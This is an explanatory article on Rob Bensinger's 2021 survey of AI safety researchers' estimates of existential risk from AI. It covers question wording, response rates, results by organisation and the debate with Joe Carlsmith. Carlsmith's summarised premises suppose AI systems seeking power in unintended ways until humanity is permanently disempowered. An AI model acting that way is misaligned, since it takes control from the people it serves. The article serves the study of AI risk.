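# Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of AI safety researchers on existential risk

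## Why the survey was run and who was asked

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger sent a short survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk to find out how likely they thought it was that AI would drastically reduce the value of the future. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on making advanced AI safe. Forty-four people replied. He asked the question in two ways, and the median answers were 20% and 30%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

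The survey was about existential catastrophe, an event that causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces how good the future can be. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. A catastrophe of the second kind could leave people alive but with no control, ever again, over what happens to them. Much of the worry about AI concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or deployers intended. The worry is mostly about systems far more capable than those of 2021, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks, and systems more capable still.

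Question 1 was about a drastic loss of future value caused by humanity doing too little technical AI safety research, which is research on how to make highly capable AI systems reliably produce good long-term outcomes. Question 2 was about the same loss caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Bensinger asked both technical researchers and strategy researchers, who study the governance of advanced AI and how its development may unfold.

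### The argument with Joe Carlsmith

The survey grew out of a quarrel over whether public estimates of this risk were too low. The estimate that set it off came from a long draft report of April 2021, written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that now has another name: it became Coefficient Giving (2025) in November 2025. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about what will happen by 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it hold. Roughly, they run:

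1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and whose picture of the world includes what they would gain from power over people.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but which still look attractive to deploy.
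4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith multiplied the six probabilities to get the chance that the whole chain holds, which came to about 5%. Someone can think every premise is more likely than not and still reach a low overall probability, since six premises at 60% each come to just under 5%.

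Carlsmith posted the draft for comment on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Bensinger replied that 5% meant being 95% confident that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which seemed very confident to him. He thought catastrophe was the natural extrapolation from the present, barring an exciting surprise, though he saw a decent chance of one. He asked what evidence would move Carlsmith above about 6% if the current evidence didn't.

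His first guess at the methodological problem was the "multiple stage fallacy". Someone who splits an outcome into many steps and doubts each one a little can end up giving almost any outcome a low probability, and will also overlook ways it could happen without every step.

But Bensinger said his more basic reason for commenting was that effective altruists had a record of giving low numbers in their public writing. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had given a chance of "at least 10%" for transformative AI (AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution) within 20 years. Karnofsky gave no upper bound, and Bensinger thought readers would anchor on 10%. In 2017 the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence over the next century at between 1% and 10%. Bensinger also suspected that some people start with a reasonable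 sense of the danger, worry that quoting 25% or 70% will make them look like crackpots, and then find a way to justify a number under 10%. He conceded that it was rude to open with this suspicion and that he did not know whether it applied to Carlsmith.

Bensinger contrasted the 80,000 Hours range with a prediction he had made in September 2017, based on private correspondence that included a discussion with a researcher he trusted outside MIRI. He predicted that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% probability to the claim that researchers will leave one or more technical AI safety problems unsolved, causing a "permanent and drastic reduction" in the future's value. If he was right, 80,000 Hours had left the opinion of four-fifths of these specialists out of its credible range without telling its readers.

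One of the five organisations was MIRI. The others were:

- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. It closed on 16 April 2024, after the university's philosophy faculty had frozen its hiring and then declined to renew its staff's contracts.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.
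- OpenAI, the company that went on to release ChatGPT.
- DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, which merged with the Brain team from Google Research in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind (2023).

Carlsmith replied that he was open to 5% being too low, though it sometimes seemed too high to him. His low-end values for the premises gave a result of about 0.1% and his high-end values about 40%, while his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He defended splitting a claim into premises by saying that refusing to do so can hide how many things have to be true at once. He thought scenarios outside his six premises accounted for no more than about half of the risk.

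He said one thing that would change his mind was if a body of experts as large and well established as climate scientists, with models as good as theirs, agreed on a much higher figure. He thought safety researchers did not meet that standard, and he mentioned "strong selection effects", because people who think the danger is great are more likely to take up the work.

He also doubted that Bensinger had predicted the researchers' opinions correctly. He wrote that, for those outside MIRI, the prediction was "in some tension with my own evidence", and he had consulted a number of these researchers while drafting. The public figures he could recall were no higher than 10%. The philosopher Toby Ord had given 10% by 2100 in a 2020 book, a 2017 expert survey by Katja Grace and colleagues had a median of 5%, and a 2008 FHI survey had a figure of 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100.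 He said he would be interested to see more public data.

Part of this gap arose because the two men were estimating different things. Carlsmith's 5% covered one type of catastrophe before 2070. Bensinger's claim had no end date, as Carlsmith himself noticed, and included any drastic loss that followed from an unsolved technical problem. A researcher could therefore consistently give 5% to Carlsmith's scenario and 15% to Bensinger's.

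Bensinger and another commenter disagreed about what probability to start from. Bensinger held that 5% is just as bold a prediction as 95%. The commenter replied that the two are not symmetrical, because most events as specific as "humans build an AI that permanently disempowers them" never happen. If an argument is the only reason to expect such an event, the commenter said, one should estimate the chance that the argument is right. Bensinger put the chance of existential catastrophe above 95% if the first AI systems to match top scientists in two unrelated hard sciences are about as opaque as the language models of 2020, and if nothing has upended the world order by then. He thought both conditions were likely to hold.

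The comment thread could not settle such a wide disagreement, but it was much easier to find out what safety researchers in general believed. One reader asked whether Bensinger was still making the 2017 claim and whether he would "want to bet on it", though they would first have to agree on who counts as an AI safety researcher. The reader also suspected, with less confidence, that the claim had been false in 2017. Bensinger replied that he was emailing Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and would report back if they checked the claim with a survey. He had been considering a survey for a while, and this exchange convinced him to run one. The bet never happened, but Bensinger would have lost it, because the survey result was well below 80%.

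Carlsmith's number later moved towards Bensinger's. In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith put the risk by 2070 at more than 10%.

### Who received the survey

Bensinger's first plan stayed close to the 2017 prediction: a single question, to technical safety researchers only, at the same five organisations. Shah suggested adding Open Philanthropy, and including people who worked on strategy and forecasting. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, proposed asking something like Question 2 as well. Bensinger took up both ideas and afterwards called them good ones. (Shah and Shulman also commented on the wording, as did the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, and he did not take all of their suggestions.)

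The changes gave a broader picture of the field. Open Philanthropy was Carlsmith's employer and, according to Coefficient Giving, had been funding AI safety work since 2015, so its staff had reason to have thought about the risk. But the changes also made the survey a slightly messier test of the prediction. The prediction had not covered Open Philanthropy, so Bensinger had to exclude its staff when he checked the result.

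Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, most of them suggested by Beth Barnes, who worked there. He sent it to everyone else through a representative at each of OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. He asked the representatives to pass it to everyone at their organisation "who researches long-term AI topics", or who had done a lot of such work in the past.

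That rule is loose enough to include a researcher who works on alignment every day but has never estimated the overall risk, and it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever forwards the message. It also excludes most people who build AI systems, since a machine-learning researcher with no particular interest in long-term questions would not qualify.

Besides the two questions, the survey had optional fields for comments and affiliation. It also had two checkboxes for people who were doing, or had done, a lot of research. One was for technical AI safety research, and the other was for governance research or strategy analysis about AGI or transformative AI. Respondents could tick both or neither. Of the 44 respondents, 27 gave an affiliation. None named DeepMind, but some of the 17 who left the field blank may have worked there.

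The figure of 117 recipients is softer than it looks. Bensinger (2021), in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, counted 17 recipients at MIRI, but for some of the other groups he had to rely on estimates:

- CHAI's representative gave a number from memory and thought it might be off by one or two.
- FHI's representative chose to send the survey widely, and guessed that five to eight of the people who got it might not really count as long-term AI researchers.
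- At OpenAI, Barnes posted it in a Slack channel (a workplace chat group) with 85 members and told people to reply only if they met the description. OpenAI's share of the 117 is Barnes's guess at how many of the 85 did.

Forty-four replies out of 117 is a response rate of about 38%. The number of eligible recipients is uncertain, but an error of up to ten in either direction would still put the rate between 35% and 41%, meaning more than half of the people invited did not answer. Bensinger warned that people's views on the risk may have affected whether they replied. This could cause non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer a survey differ from those who do not, and a more accurate count of recipients would not correct it.

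The survey was open for 23 days, from 3 to 26 May, but some people did not receive it until 17 May, which left them nine days to respond. Receiving it late seems to have made little difference to response rates. Excluding anyone who gave no affiliation, Bensinger found rates of about 30% among people who received it on 3 or 4 May, 29% among those who received it on 10 May, and 28% among those who received it between 15 and 17 May.

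On 28 May, two days after the survey closed, Bensinger published the questions and the method with the results blacked out, so that readers could guess the answers first. He posted the results on 1 June, along with a spreadsheet of the individual responses with the names removed.

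## What the two questions asked and how respondents understood them

In both questions, Bensinger asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in Question 1 and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in Question 2.

Three notes followed the questions, and Bensinger reprinted them in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021):

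- In Note A he defined technical AI safety research, and specified that he meant work of good quality.
- In Note B he explained that Question 1 was a comparison between our world and one that is as similar as possible, except that it puts "a huge civilizational effort" into this research.
- In Note C he explained why he was asking both questions. Someone who thinks misalignment would remain a serious danger even after such an effort might give a lower answer to Question 1 than to Question 2.

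### The comparison in Question 1

To make the huge effort concrete, Bensinger suggested imagining that whole-brain emulation, a technology for running a human mind as software, becomes available well before AGI. Ten thousand top researchers, well managed and coordinated, use it to work together on technical AI safety for 200 subjective years (years as the researchers experience them). He asked respondents to assume that the technology changes nothing else about the world. Bensinger added that he did not mean a comparison with a world where God hands humanity a perfect program, though he didn't mind if respondents thought the two were equivalent.

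The two questions can therefore be written as:

- Question 1 = P(existential catastrophe here, and none in the world with the huge effort)
- Question 2 = P(existential catastrophe here, caused by misalignment)

Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways the future could go, misalignment causes a catastrophe in 30 of them, and the huge research effort would have prevented 20 of those catastrophes. The answer to Question 2 is 30%, and the answer to Question 1 is 20%, provided the research would not have prevented any other kind of catastrophe or caused new ones. These percentages match the survey's medians, though no respondent gave exactly that pair.

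The 20% chance of catastrophe in Question 1 is included in the 30% chance in Question 2, so the two answers can't be added to get 50%. One respondent answered 98% and 96%, which would add up to an impossible 194%.

A low answer to Question 1 also doesn't necessarily mean that a respondent thinks AI is safe. A researcher who believes that misalignment has a 90% chance of ruining the future, and that no amount of research would help, should answer 0%.

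Neither question had a time limit, whereas Carlsmith's estimate stopped at 2070. Bensinger also didn't ask respondents to assume that anyone will build AGI, so someone could have given low answers because they doubted it would ever exist. The respondent with the lowest answer to Question 2, who worked at OpenAI, gave 1.9% and 2% but put the chance that humans achieve AGI at about 94%, so such doubt doesn't explain their low answers.

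Note B led at least one reader to change his answer to Question 1. Before the results came out, a forum user who was trying to predict them also gave his own answer of 2.5%, having taken the question to be about catastrophes caused mainly by too little of the right research. After reading the note, he raised his answer to about 4%. He also found the thought experiment a bit odd. He thought ten thousand capable people with 200 years would notice fairly early that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical, and would move into moral philosophy, political science and AI governance, or do that work under a technical label.

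### Why one answer could be higher than the other

Most respondents gave a higher answer to Question 2, and several explained why. The most common reason was that good research doesn't help if nobody acts on it. A strategy researcher at FHI, who answered 10% to Question 1 and 12% to Question 2, wrote that the people who build AGI "might not follow what the technical research says to do". If they would ignore even adequate research, the catastrophe would happen anyway, so it doesn't count toward Question 1.

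A technical researcher at MIRI saw a much larger gap, with answers of 26% and 66%, and gave three reasons for it:

- Researchers may solve alignment, but whoever builds the first transformative AI may apply the solution badly or not at all.
- Aligned systems may always be less capable than misaligned ones, so that competition pushes developers towards the dangerous kind.
- Alignment may be impossible.

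The widest gap came from someone who answered 20% and 90%. They thought technical research was necessary but not sufficient, and that avoiding catastrophe would take a major effort on a much broader range of things. A strategy researcher at Open Philanthropy, who answered 20% and 50%, attributed the gap to work on deployment, which they considered very important but did not count as technical research.

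One technical researcher thought the two answers should be close together, and gave 25% and 30%. They reasoned that a civilisation willing to pause everything for such long research would also be willing to make its AI systems somewhat less competitive, and that this would remove most of the risk. This seems to assume more than Bensinger's thought experiment did. He stipulated that the rest of the world stays the same, and emulated researchers might get through 200 subjective years without anyone pausing anything. Another respondent, who gave 20% for both, similarly thought that a world making such a huge technical effort would probably also do far more work on governance and ethics, and wasn't sure how to allow for that.

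In the invented example, the answer to Question 1 can't be higher than the answer to Question 2, because everything Question 1 covers is also part of Question 2. A few respondents did give a higher answer to Question 1, which could be consistent if they thought safety research would also prevent catastrophes unrelated to misalignment. For example, if the huge effort would prevent 28 of the 30 misalignment catastrophes and 5 others, the answer would be 33% for Question 1 and 30% for Question 2.

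The respondent who answered 10% and 5% wrote that, with a truly massive effort, technical AI research might fix failures of coordination between people, and so help to prevent nuclear war or climate change, or make societies better at resisting authoritarianism. They said they didn't really know what probability to put on that. Another, who answered 73% and 70%, gave some weight to existential risks from AI "other than alignment that have technical solutions".

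The respondent who answered 98% to Question 1 and 96% to Question 2 saw a remote possibility that people would deliberately salvage a small amount of value, orders of magnitude less than full alignment would have brought. That outcome would count under Question 1, because better research would have achieved far more, but not under Question 2, because the AI would have done what its deployers intended.

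### Phrases that people read differently

The comments support Rohin Shah's point in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2021) that the results could be quite sensitive to the wording of the questions. He advised readers to look at the exact questions for this reason.

Respondents interpreted "not doing enough research" in Question 1 differently. A technical researcher at CHAI, who answered 68% and 63%, included cases in which some people do enough research but others don't know about it, don't care, or apply it incorrectly. The FHI researcher quoted above left such cases out. Note B is a reason to leave them out when the same people would have ignored the research in the other world, but a respondent could reasonably think that 200 years of work would produce methods that are harder to ignore or misapply.

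An OpenAI researcher was unsure whether the ten thousand researchers would build the first AGI themselves or hand a blueprint to someone else. The respondent assumed a blueprint, which the builders might not follow, and answered 15% to Question 1 and 30% to Question 2. If the ten thousand researchers were the builders, the respondent's answer to Question 1 would also have been about 30%.

Respondents also imagined efforts of different size and scope. One MIRI researcher, who answered 50% to Question 1, pictured alignment research going much better than it has, not an ideal civilisational effort. Another respondent, who answered 60% and 80%, said their first answer might go up if "technical" included philosophy and social science. They were also unsure what Question 2 was comparing the default future with. They assumed it was a future in which AI systems somehow do what their deployers want,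 but thought Bensinger might have meant one in which humanity seriously attempts alignment.

The words "wanted/intended" in Question 2 posed a harder problem. A MIRI researcher who answered 80% and 70% thought a lot depended on whether the words meant the deployers' current values or the values they would hold after some process of reflection. For example, a company might build an AI that gives its customers exactly what they ask for, even though they would have been horrified by the result if they had thought about it for longer. The AI would have done what people wanted in the first sense but not in the second.

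A strategy researcher at Open Philanthropy interpreted the phrase even more broadly. Their 50% estimate included the possibility that human preferences are so incoherent, and depend so much on how people arrive at them, that no AI could have done better than shape them into something arbitrary and then satisfy that. They doubted that this was a central example of what Bensinger was asking about.

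Three people gave a second figure for Question 2 under a different reading:

- A strategy researcher at FHI answered 50%, but thought 15% might be right on the most plausible narrow reading. Humanity may need advanced AI to reach anything close to the best possible future, so the 50% included futures in which nobody ever develops it. It is a stretch to call those futures cases of misalignment, as the respondent recognised.
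- A technical researcher at FHI answered 56%, taking the question to be about AI systems that do things systematically bad for the value of the future. Read literally, it is about systems that disobey their deployers, and the deployers' own intentions might be bad, in which case disobedience could make the future better. On the literal reading this respondent's answer was 38%.
- The MIRI researcher who answered 96% expected that the people deploying the AI might simply not care what it did. They still counted the resulting disaster as unintended, since even careless people would at the back of their minds expect something other than "instant death". Without such cases their answer might have been 85%.

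All three second figures are lower than the first, the FHI strategy researcher's by more than two-thirds. But replacing the first figures with these would leave the median for Question 2 at 30%. The comments can't show how many other people would have answered differently under another reading, because many respondents didn't comment on the wording.

### How much has to be lost

Bensinger did not specify how large a loss would count as drastic. The respondent who answered 20% to both questions found the phrase confusing. It could mean that humanity or its future is destroyed, or that the future is wonderful but could have been far better. They would have answered below 20% for the first meaning alone and above 20% for the second, so they tried to pick a number in between.

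After the results came out, a reader on the EA Forum asked whether Bensinger meant a drastic loss in relative or absolute terms. If the future could be astronomically valuable, losing even 0.1% of it would be an enormous absolute loss but a small relative one. Bensinger replied that he meant a large relative loss, which was why he had written "overall" and borrowed some language from Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, includes risks that could "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth.

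That still left open how large a relative loss had to be to count. Bensinger thought that losing one galaxy would not be an existential catastrophe, because it is such a small part of what humanity could reach, but that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies clearly would be. The reader objected that some people who care most about the long-term future would regard getting 90% of the possible value as basically a win. Another commenter quoted Toby Ord, who counts an event as an existential catastrophe only if it destroys most of humanity's potential and "very little remains". Losses of 10% or even 40% fall far short of that standard.

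Bensinger found it odd not to count a 40% loss. But after rereading Bostrom's later writing, he concluded that Bostrom's idea of existential risk was close to Ord's and his own was nonstandard. He still considered his version more useful, but thought it was perhaps just as well that he had left it out of the survey, since respondents had probably assumed something closer to Ord's. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves found that what makes an event an existential catastrophe is not completely clear and that the terminology is not uniform.

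Bensinger explained that he had left the threshold vague on purpose so that people wouldn't fixate on it. Many scenarios in which AGI goes wrong are so extreme that the exact figure makes no difference. If failure almost always destroys at least 98% of the future's value, it doesn't matter whether the threshold is 50% or 80%. He had also considered asking about "existential risk" without defining it, but worried that some people would take that to mean extinction.

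This defence works for respondents who expect AI failures to be nearly total. It works less well for someone like the Open Philanthropy researcher who worried about incoherent preferences and whose 50% included futures that might be only moderately worse than the alternatives. The reader who had started the discussion suggested asking about several thresholds, such as 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%. The reader thought most safety researchers might give nearly the same answer to each, but that it would be worth knowing if they didn't. Bensinger conceded that he might do it differently if he ran the survey again, and that a number would make the expected loss easier to calculate.

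### Were the highest answers conditional?

On LessWrong, another discussion site where Bensinger posted the results, a commenter thought a few of the answers looked very high. The commenter suggested that, despite Note B, some people might have estimated the chance of losing the future's value *if* safety research is insufficient, or *if* AI systems are misaligned.

Misreading Question 2 as conditional on misalignment could greatly change a respondent's answer. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that highly capable AI systems will be misaligned, and a 90% chance that this would ruin the future if it happened. Their answer should be 36% (0.4 × 0.9), but they would write 90% if they misread the question.

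Another commenter replied that they knew at least one person working on long-term AI risk who assigned probabilities that high to the questions as asked. They didn't know whether that person had taken the survey, but expected that the people who gave those answers meant them. The comment from the respondent who answered 98% and 96% supports this, because it describes what they expected to happen without assuming that AI is misaligned. The three other people who answered 92% or more to Question 2 left no comments.

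## The answers and how widely they spread

Of the 44 people who replied, 43 gave a single number for each question. Their mean answer was about 30% for Question 1 and 40% for Question 2, each 10 points above the median. Bensinger published the means, the medians and a few figures for particular groups, but he didn't plan to analyse the data himself and invited others to do so. Figures marked "recomputed" come from his public spreadsheet, not from his posts.

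The remaining respondent gave ranges of 10% to 50% for Question 1 and 10% to 90% for Question 2. They called this a "conscientious semi-objection", which seemed more cooperative than not replying. Their probabilities were very unstable but seemed to stay within these ranges in practice. They were much happier saying that AI risk is among the most valuable problems to work on, and that some group should treat it as a top priority and assume nobody else will solve it. They had come to think that probabilities are critical for some decisions about which cause to work on, but don't help the people trying to take direct responsibility for solving the problem.

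Leaving this person out makes little difference to the medians. Counting them at any single number within their ranges would leave the median for Question 1 at 20% and put the median for Question 2 between 30% and 32.5% (recomputed).

### The overall pattern

Answers to Question 1 ran from 1.9% to 98%, and answers to Question 2 from 2% to 98%. In betting terms, the most optimistic respondent put the odds at about 49 to 1 against a catastrophe of the kind in Question 2, and the most pessimistic put them at 49 to 1 in favour. These were not just a couple of eccentrics at either end of an otherwise agreed field, as the recomputed counts show:

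| Answer | Question 1 (people) | Question 2 (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6 | 4 |
| Exactly 10% | 10 | 5 |
| 11–24% | 10 | 8 |
| 25–49% | 6 | 8 |
| 50–74% | 6 | 12 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 6 |

Even the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 50% for Question 1 and from 15% to 63% for Question 2 (recomputed). On Question 2, 18 of the 43 people gave 50% or more, and nine gave 10% or less.

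The means are higher than the medians because the answers are skewed. The median answer to Question 1 is 20%, so an answer can be at most 20 points below it but up to 80 points above it. Very high answers raise the mean because it depends on the value of every answer, while the median depends only on the middle one. The statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, explains that the heavier tail of skewed data pulls the mean towards it.

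High answers pull the mean for Question 1 well above the median. Nine people answered with more than 50%, and their answers make up over half of the sum used to calculate the mean. If each of them had said 50% instead, the mean would have fallen from 30% to 24% and the median would have stayed at 20% (recomputed). So "the average researcher said 30%" and "the typical researcher said 20%" are both fair descriptions of the same answers. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, has a similar gap, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

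Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer to Question 2 than to Question 1, nine gave the same answer to both, and five gave a lower one (recomputed). The medians for the two questions are 10 points apart, but the median difference between one person's two answers was only 5 points (recomputed). One person's answers were 70 points apart. No one gave the median answer to both questions. The closest were two people who answered 25% and 30%.

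The spread across respondents was therefore much larger than the gap between most respondents' own answers to the two questions. One reader who commented on *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* found the wide spread surprising and suggested that future surveys ask for both an "inside view", based on a person's own reasoning, and an "all-things-considered" view, which also accounts for other people's opinions. The reader expected the all-things-considered answers to be closer together. Bensinger's survey didn't separate the two, so some respondents may have moved their answers towards their colleagues' while others reported only their own reasoning.

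### Differences between groups

Much of the spread is related to where people worked. Bensinger published both medians for MIRI and the Question 2 medians for OpenAI and for people who gave no affiliation. The other medians in this table are recomputed.

| Group | People | Question 1 median | Question 2 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% | 26% |
| FHI | 10 | 10% | 15% |
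| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 17.5% | 42.5% |
| No affiliation given | 16 | 20% | 35% |
| Technical researchers only | 26 | 22.5% | 35% |
| Strategy researchers only | 10 | 12% | 16.5% |

The last two rows regroup people by the kind of research they did, so they overlap with the rows above. They leave out the six people who ticked neither box and the two who ticked both. The person who gave ranges is missing from the "no affiliation" row, which would otherwise have 17 people.

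Only two people named CHAI, too few for a useful median. One answered 10% and 15%, and the other 68% and 63%.

Respondents from MIRI gave mean answers of 70% to Question 1 and 80% to Question 2, compared with about 19% and about 28% among people who named any other organisation. Bensinger gave the medians for this second group as 10% and 26%, but the Question 1 median in the spreadsheet is 12.5%. The lowest answer to Question 1 from anyone at MIRI was 26%, higher than the highest from OpenAI or Open Philanthropy (both 25%).

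Forum users had expected MIRI to be more pessimistic, though not necessarily by this much. Before the results came out, one commenter on *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* guessed that the mean answer to Question 1 would be 40% at MIRI and 7% elsewhere, and both guesses were far too low.

The answers from the five people who named MIRI don't account for the overall result, however. Without them, the medians are 15% and 30% (recomputed), so the first falls by 5 points and the second stays the same. The means fall further, to about 25% and 35% (recomputed), because four of the five gave some of the highest answers in the survey.

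Some MIRI staff may remain in the data, since 17 people left the affiliation field blank. Five of those 17 answered 60% or more to Question 1, compared with one of the 22 people who named an organisation other than MIRI. Some of the five may have worked at MIRI, or people with high estimates may have been less willing to say where they worked. If all five did work at MIRI, removing them as well would lower the medians to 14% and 22% (recomputed). The drop on Question 2 would be noticeable, but both medians would still be well above the 5% that Carlsmith had given for his narrower question.

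Technical researchers gave higher answers than strategy researchers. MIRI respondents again account for part of the difference, because all five people who named MIRI did technical work (one ticked both technical and strategy). The recomputed medians for technical researchers who didn't name MIRI are 20% and 30%, still above the strategy researchers' 12% and 16.5%.

The strategy group is too small to put much weight on this difference. Of its ten answers to Question 2, the sixth lowest is 18% and the seventh is 50%, so two more strategy researchers with high estimates would have raised the group's median from 16.5% to 34%. The OpenAI and Open Philanthropy medians, based on six and four people, are even easier to shift, and none of these figures represents the organisation's own opinion.

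### Testing the 2017 prediction

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would put the risk above 10%. He considered Question 1 reasonably close to that prediction, and to check it he counted only the 19 people who named one of those organisations and said they did a lot of technical or strategy research.

Eleven of the 19, or 58%, gave more than 10%. Among the 15 who did technical research, ten did, or 67%. Bensinger called the first result "a far cry" from what he had predicted. He thought it at least partly reflected changes in the field since 2017. But he also thought it cast some doubt on the original claim, and that he should certainly have hedged more when he repeated that claim in 2021. The survey can't separate these two explanations, because it has no answers from 2017 to compare with.

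Bensinger's prediction missed largely because it specified "more than" 10%. Five of the 19 answered exactly 10%, and if the prediction had said "at least 10%", 16 of the 19 would have counted, or 84% (recomputed). People asked for a rough probability tend to pick round numbers, and 10% was the most common answer to Question 1 in the whole survey, so those who gave it probably had no firm view that the risk was 10% rather than 11%. The prediction was still wrong as written, but only three of these researchers gave less than 10%.

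The answers to Question 2 are much closer to the prediction. Fifteen of the same 19 people (79%, recomputed) gave a probability above 10%. But Question 2 also counts disasters that better research wouldn't have prevented, which makes it an easier test than the one Bensinger chose.

MIRI's respondents affect this result more than they affect the overall medians. All five gave more than 10%, so they make up nearly half of the eleven who did. Of the 14 researchers from FHI, CHAI and OpenAI, only six gave more than 10% (43%, recomputed), although another five gave exactly 10%. This supports Carlsmith's doubts about the prediction.

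### How much the missing answers could matter

Across the whole survey, 27 people answered Question 1 with a probability above 10%. That is 63% of the 43 who gave single numbers, but only 23% of the roughly 117 people Bensinger invited.

The share among everyone invited depends on how the people who didn't respond would have answered. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) show how to calculate the limits for election polls when a pollster knows nothing about the nonrespondents. The lower limit assumes that none of them would have said yes, and the upper limit assumes that all of them would have.

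For Question 1 there are 74 unknown answers, from the 73 people who didn't reply and the one who gave a range. The recomputed limits are:

- Lowest possible share above 10%: 27 ÷ 117 = 23%
- Highest possible share above 10%: (27 + 74) ÷ 117 = 86%

If a pollster in this position has to give one figure, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint, because it minimizes the largest possible error. Here the midpoint is about 55%, which could be off by up to 32 points in either direction. The plain figure of 63% could be too high by up to 40 points.

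The method puts no limits on the median, because more than half of the 117 people invited didn't answer. The median for the whole group would be 0% if every missing answer were 0%, and 100% if every missing answer were 100%.

Neither extreme is believable. The true share could be 23% only if every MIRI researcher who did not answer put the risk at 10% or less, yet all five who named MIRI as their affiliation put it at 26% or more. A milder assumption is that people with missing answers were 20 percentage points less likely than the others to give more than 10%, which would make the share among everyone invited about 50% (recomputed). The survey data can't be used to check whether 20 points is too much or too little.

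Bensinger checked whether his colleagues at MIRI had been especially likely to reply. MIRI staff were 17 of the 117 people invited (about 15%) and five of the 27 respondents who named an employer (about 19%). The difference is small, and one fewer reply from MIRI would have removed it. But the comparison covers only respondents who said where they worked, and it can't show whether the more worried people within each organisation were the ones who answered.

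### How firmly people held their numbers

Of the 26 people who left comments, about a dozen warned that their numbers were rough, unstable or based on little thought. One technical researcher at CHAI had spent about three minutes on the question, though they had thought about related issues for many days. A former AI researcher at Open Philanthropy, who hadn't worked on the subject for about four years, described their answers of 25% and 35% as a general impression. Another respondent called their numbers "a bit made-up".

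Some respondents indicated how much their answers might change. The CHAI researcher who answered 68% and 63% gave answers to the nearest 3 percentage points, but thought that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could easily shift them by tens of points. A technical researcher at FHI, who answered 20% and 40%, was so uncertain that "people shouldn't take these numbers seriously", and could probably have been persuaded in either direction. A strategy researcher at FHI saw the risk as below 10% from some perspectives and much higher from others, and had no well-considered way of combining them.

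Shifts of that size could move someone from one end of the middle half of the answers to the other. They would also make the 2017 test fairly arbitrary for anyone close to 10%. The overall medians might not change much, since upward and downward shifts could offset each other, unless something pushed most people in the same direction.

A few respondents were more settled in their answers. The OpenAI researcher who gave the lowest answer to Question 2 took their low probabilities "quite seriously". Another technical researcher at OpenAI, who answered 10% and 30%, had been thinking about similar questions for years and mostly matched Bensinger's questions to answers they already had. Those answers hadn't changed significantly in about two years, and the respondent wondered whether that was a reason to look for something that might change them.

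## How the results were explained and quoted

Several readers had expected lower numbers. Michael Aird, the forum user who raised his own answer to 4% after reading Note B, kept a database of published estimates of existential risk. Before the results came out, he predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% for Question 1, but the actual figures were about 30% and 20%. His guesses were too low both for MIRI respondents and for everyone else.

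Other forecasters came closer. One, who spent less than half an hour on it, expected averages of around 20% with a wide spread, for instance 15% on the first question and 30% on the second. Another predicted a median of 10% for the first question, though their own estimate was 20%, which turned out to be the median. This person couldn't remember afterwards why they had expected the researchers to be less worried than they were.

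Aird then compared the results with about 15 earlier estimates in his database. The survey's estimates ranked roughly fourth highest, above those of Carlsmith, Ord and Christiano, and clearly below only those of the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. This surprised Aird because many of the earlier estimates came from people at the organisations Bensinger surveyed, so he expected the answers of 44 people to fall near the middle. He would have been just as surprised if the survey had ranked fourth lowest.

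Ord's estimate covered only the next century, and Christiano's covered only one type of alignment failure, so both should be lower than an answer to a question with no end date. Aird knew this but doubted that it explained the whole gap.

Bensinger guessed that optimists had been more likely to publish a number. People with high estimates may fear looking like crackpots, a concern he had already raised with Carlsmith, or may keep quiet to avoid starting a panic. Since so few people had published anything, one or two early optimists could also have set the tone by chance. Another commenter had noticed something similar in their own conversations. They unintentionally gave uncharacteristically low probabilities for how soon transformative AI would arrive when talking to people who might be put off by high ones.

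Aird replied that if this were the explanation, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than public statements. But three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower numbers than Bensinger's. One of them was less than a year old and had gone to many of the same organisations.

### The survey from August 2020

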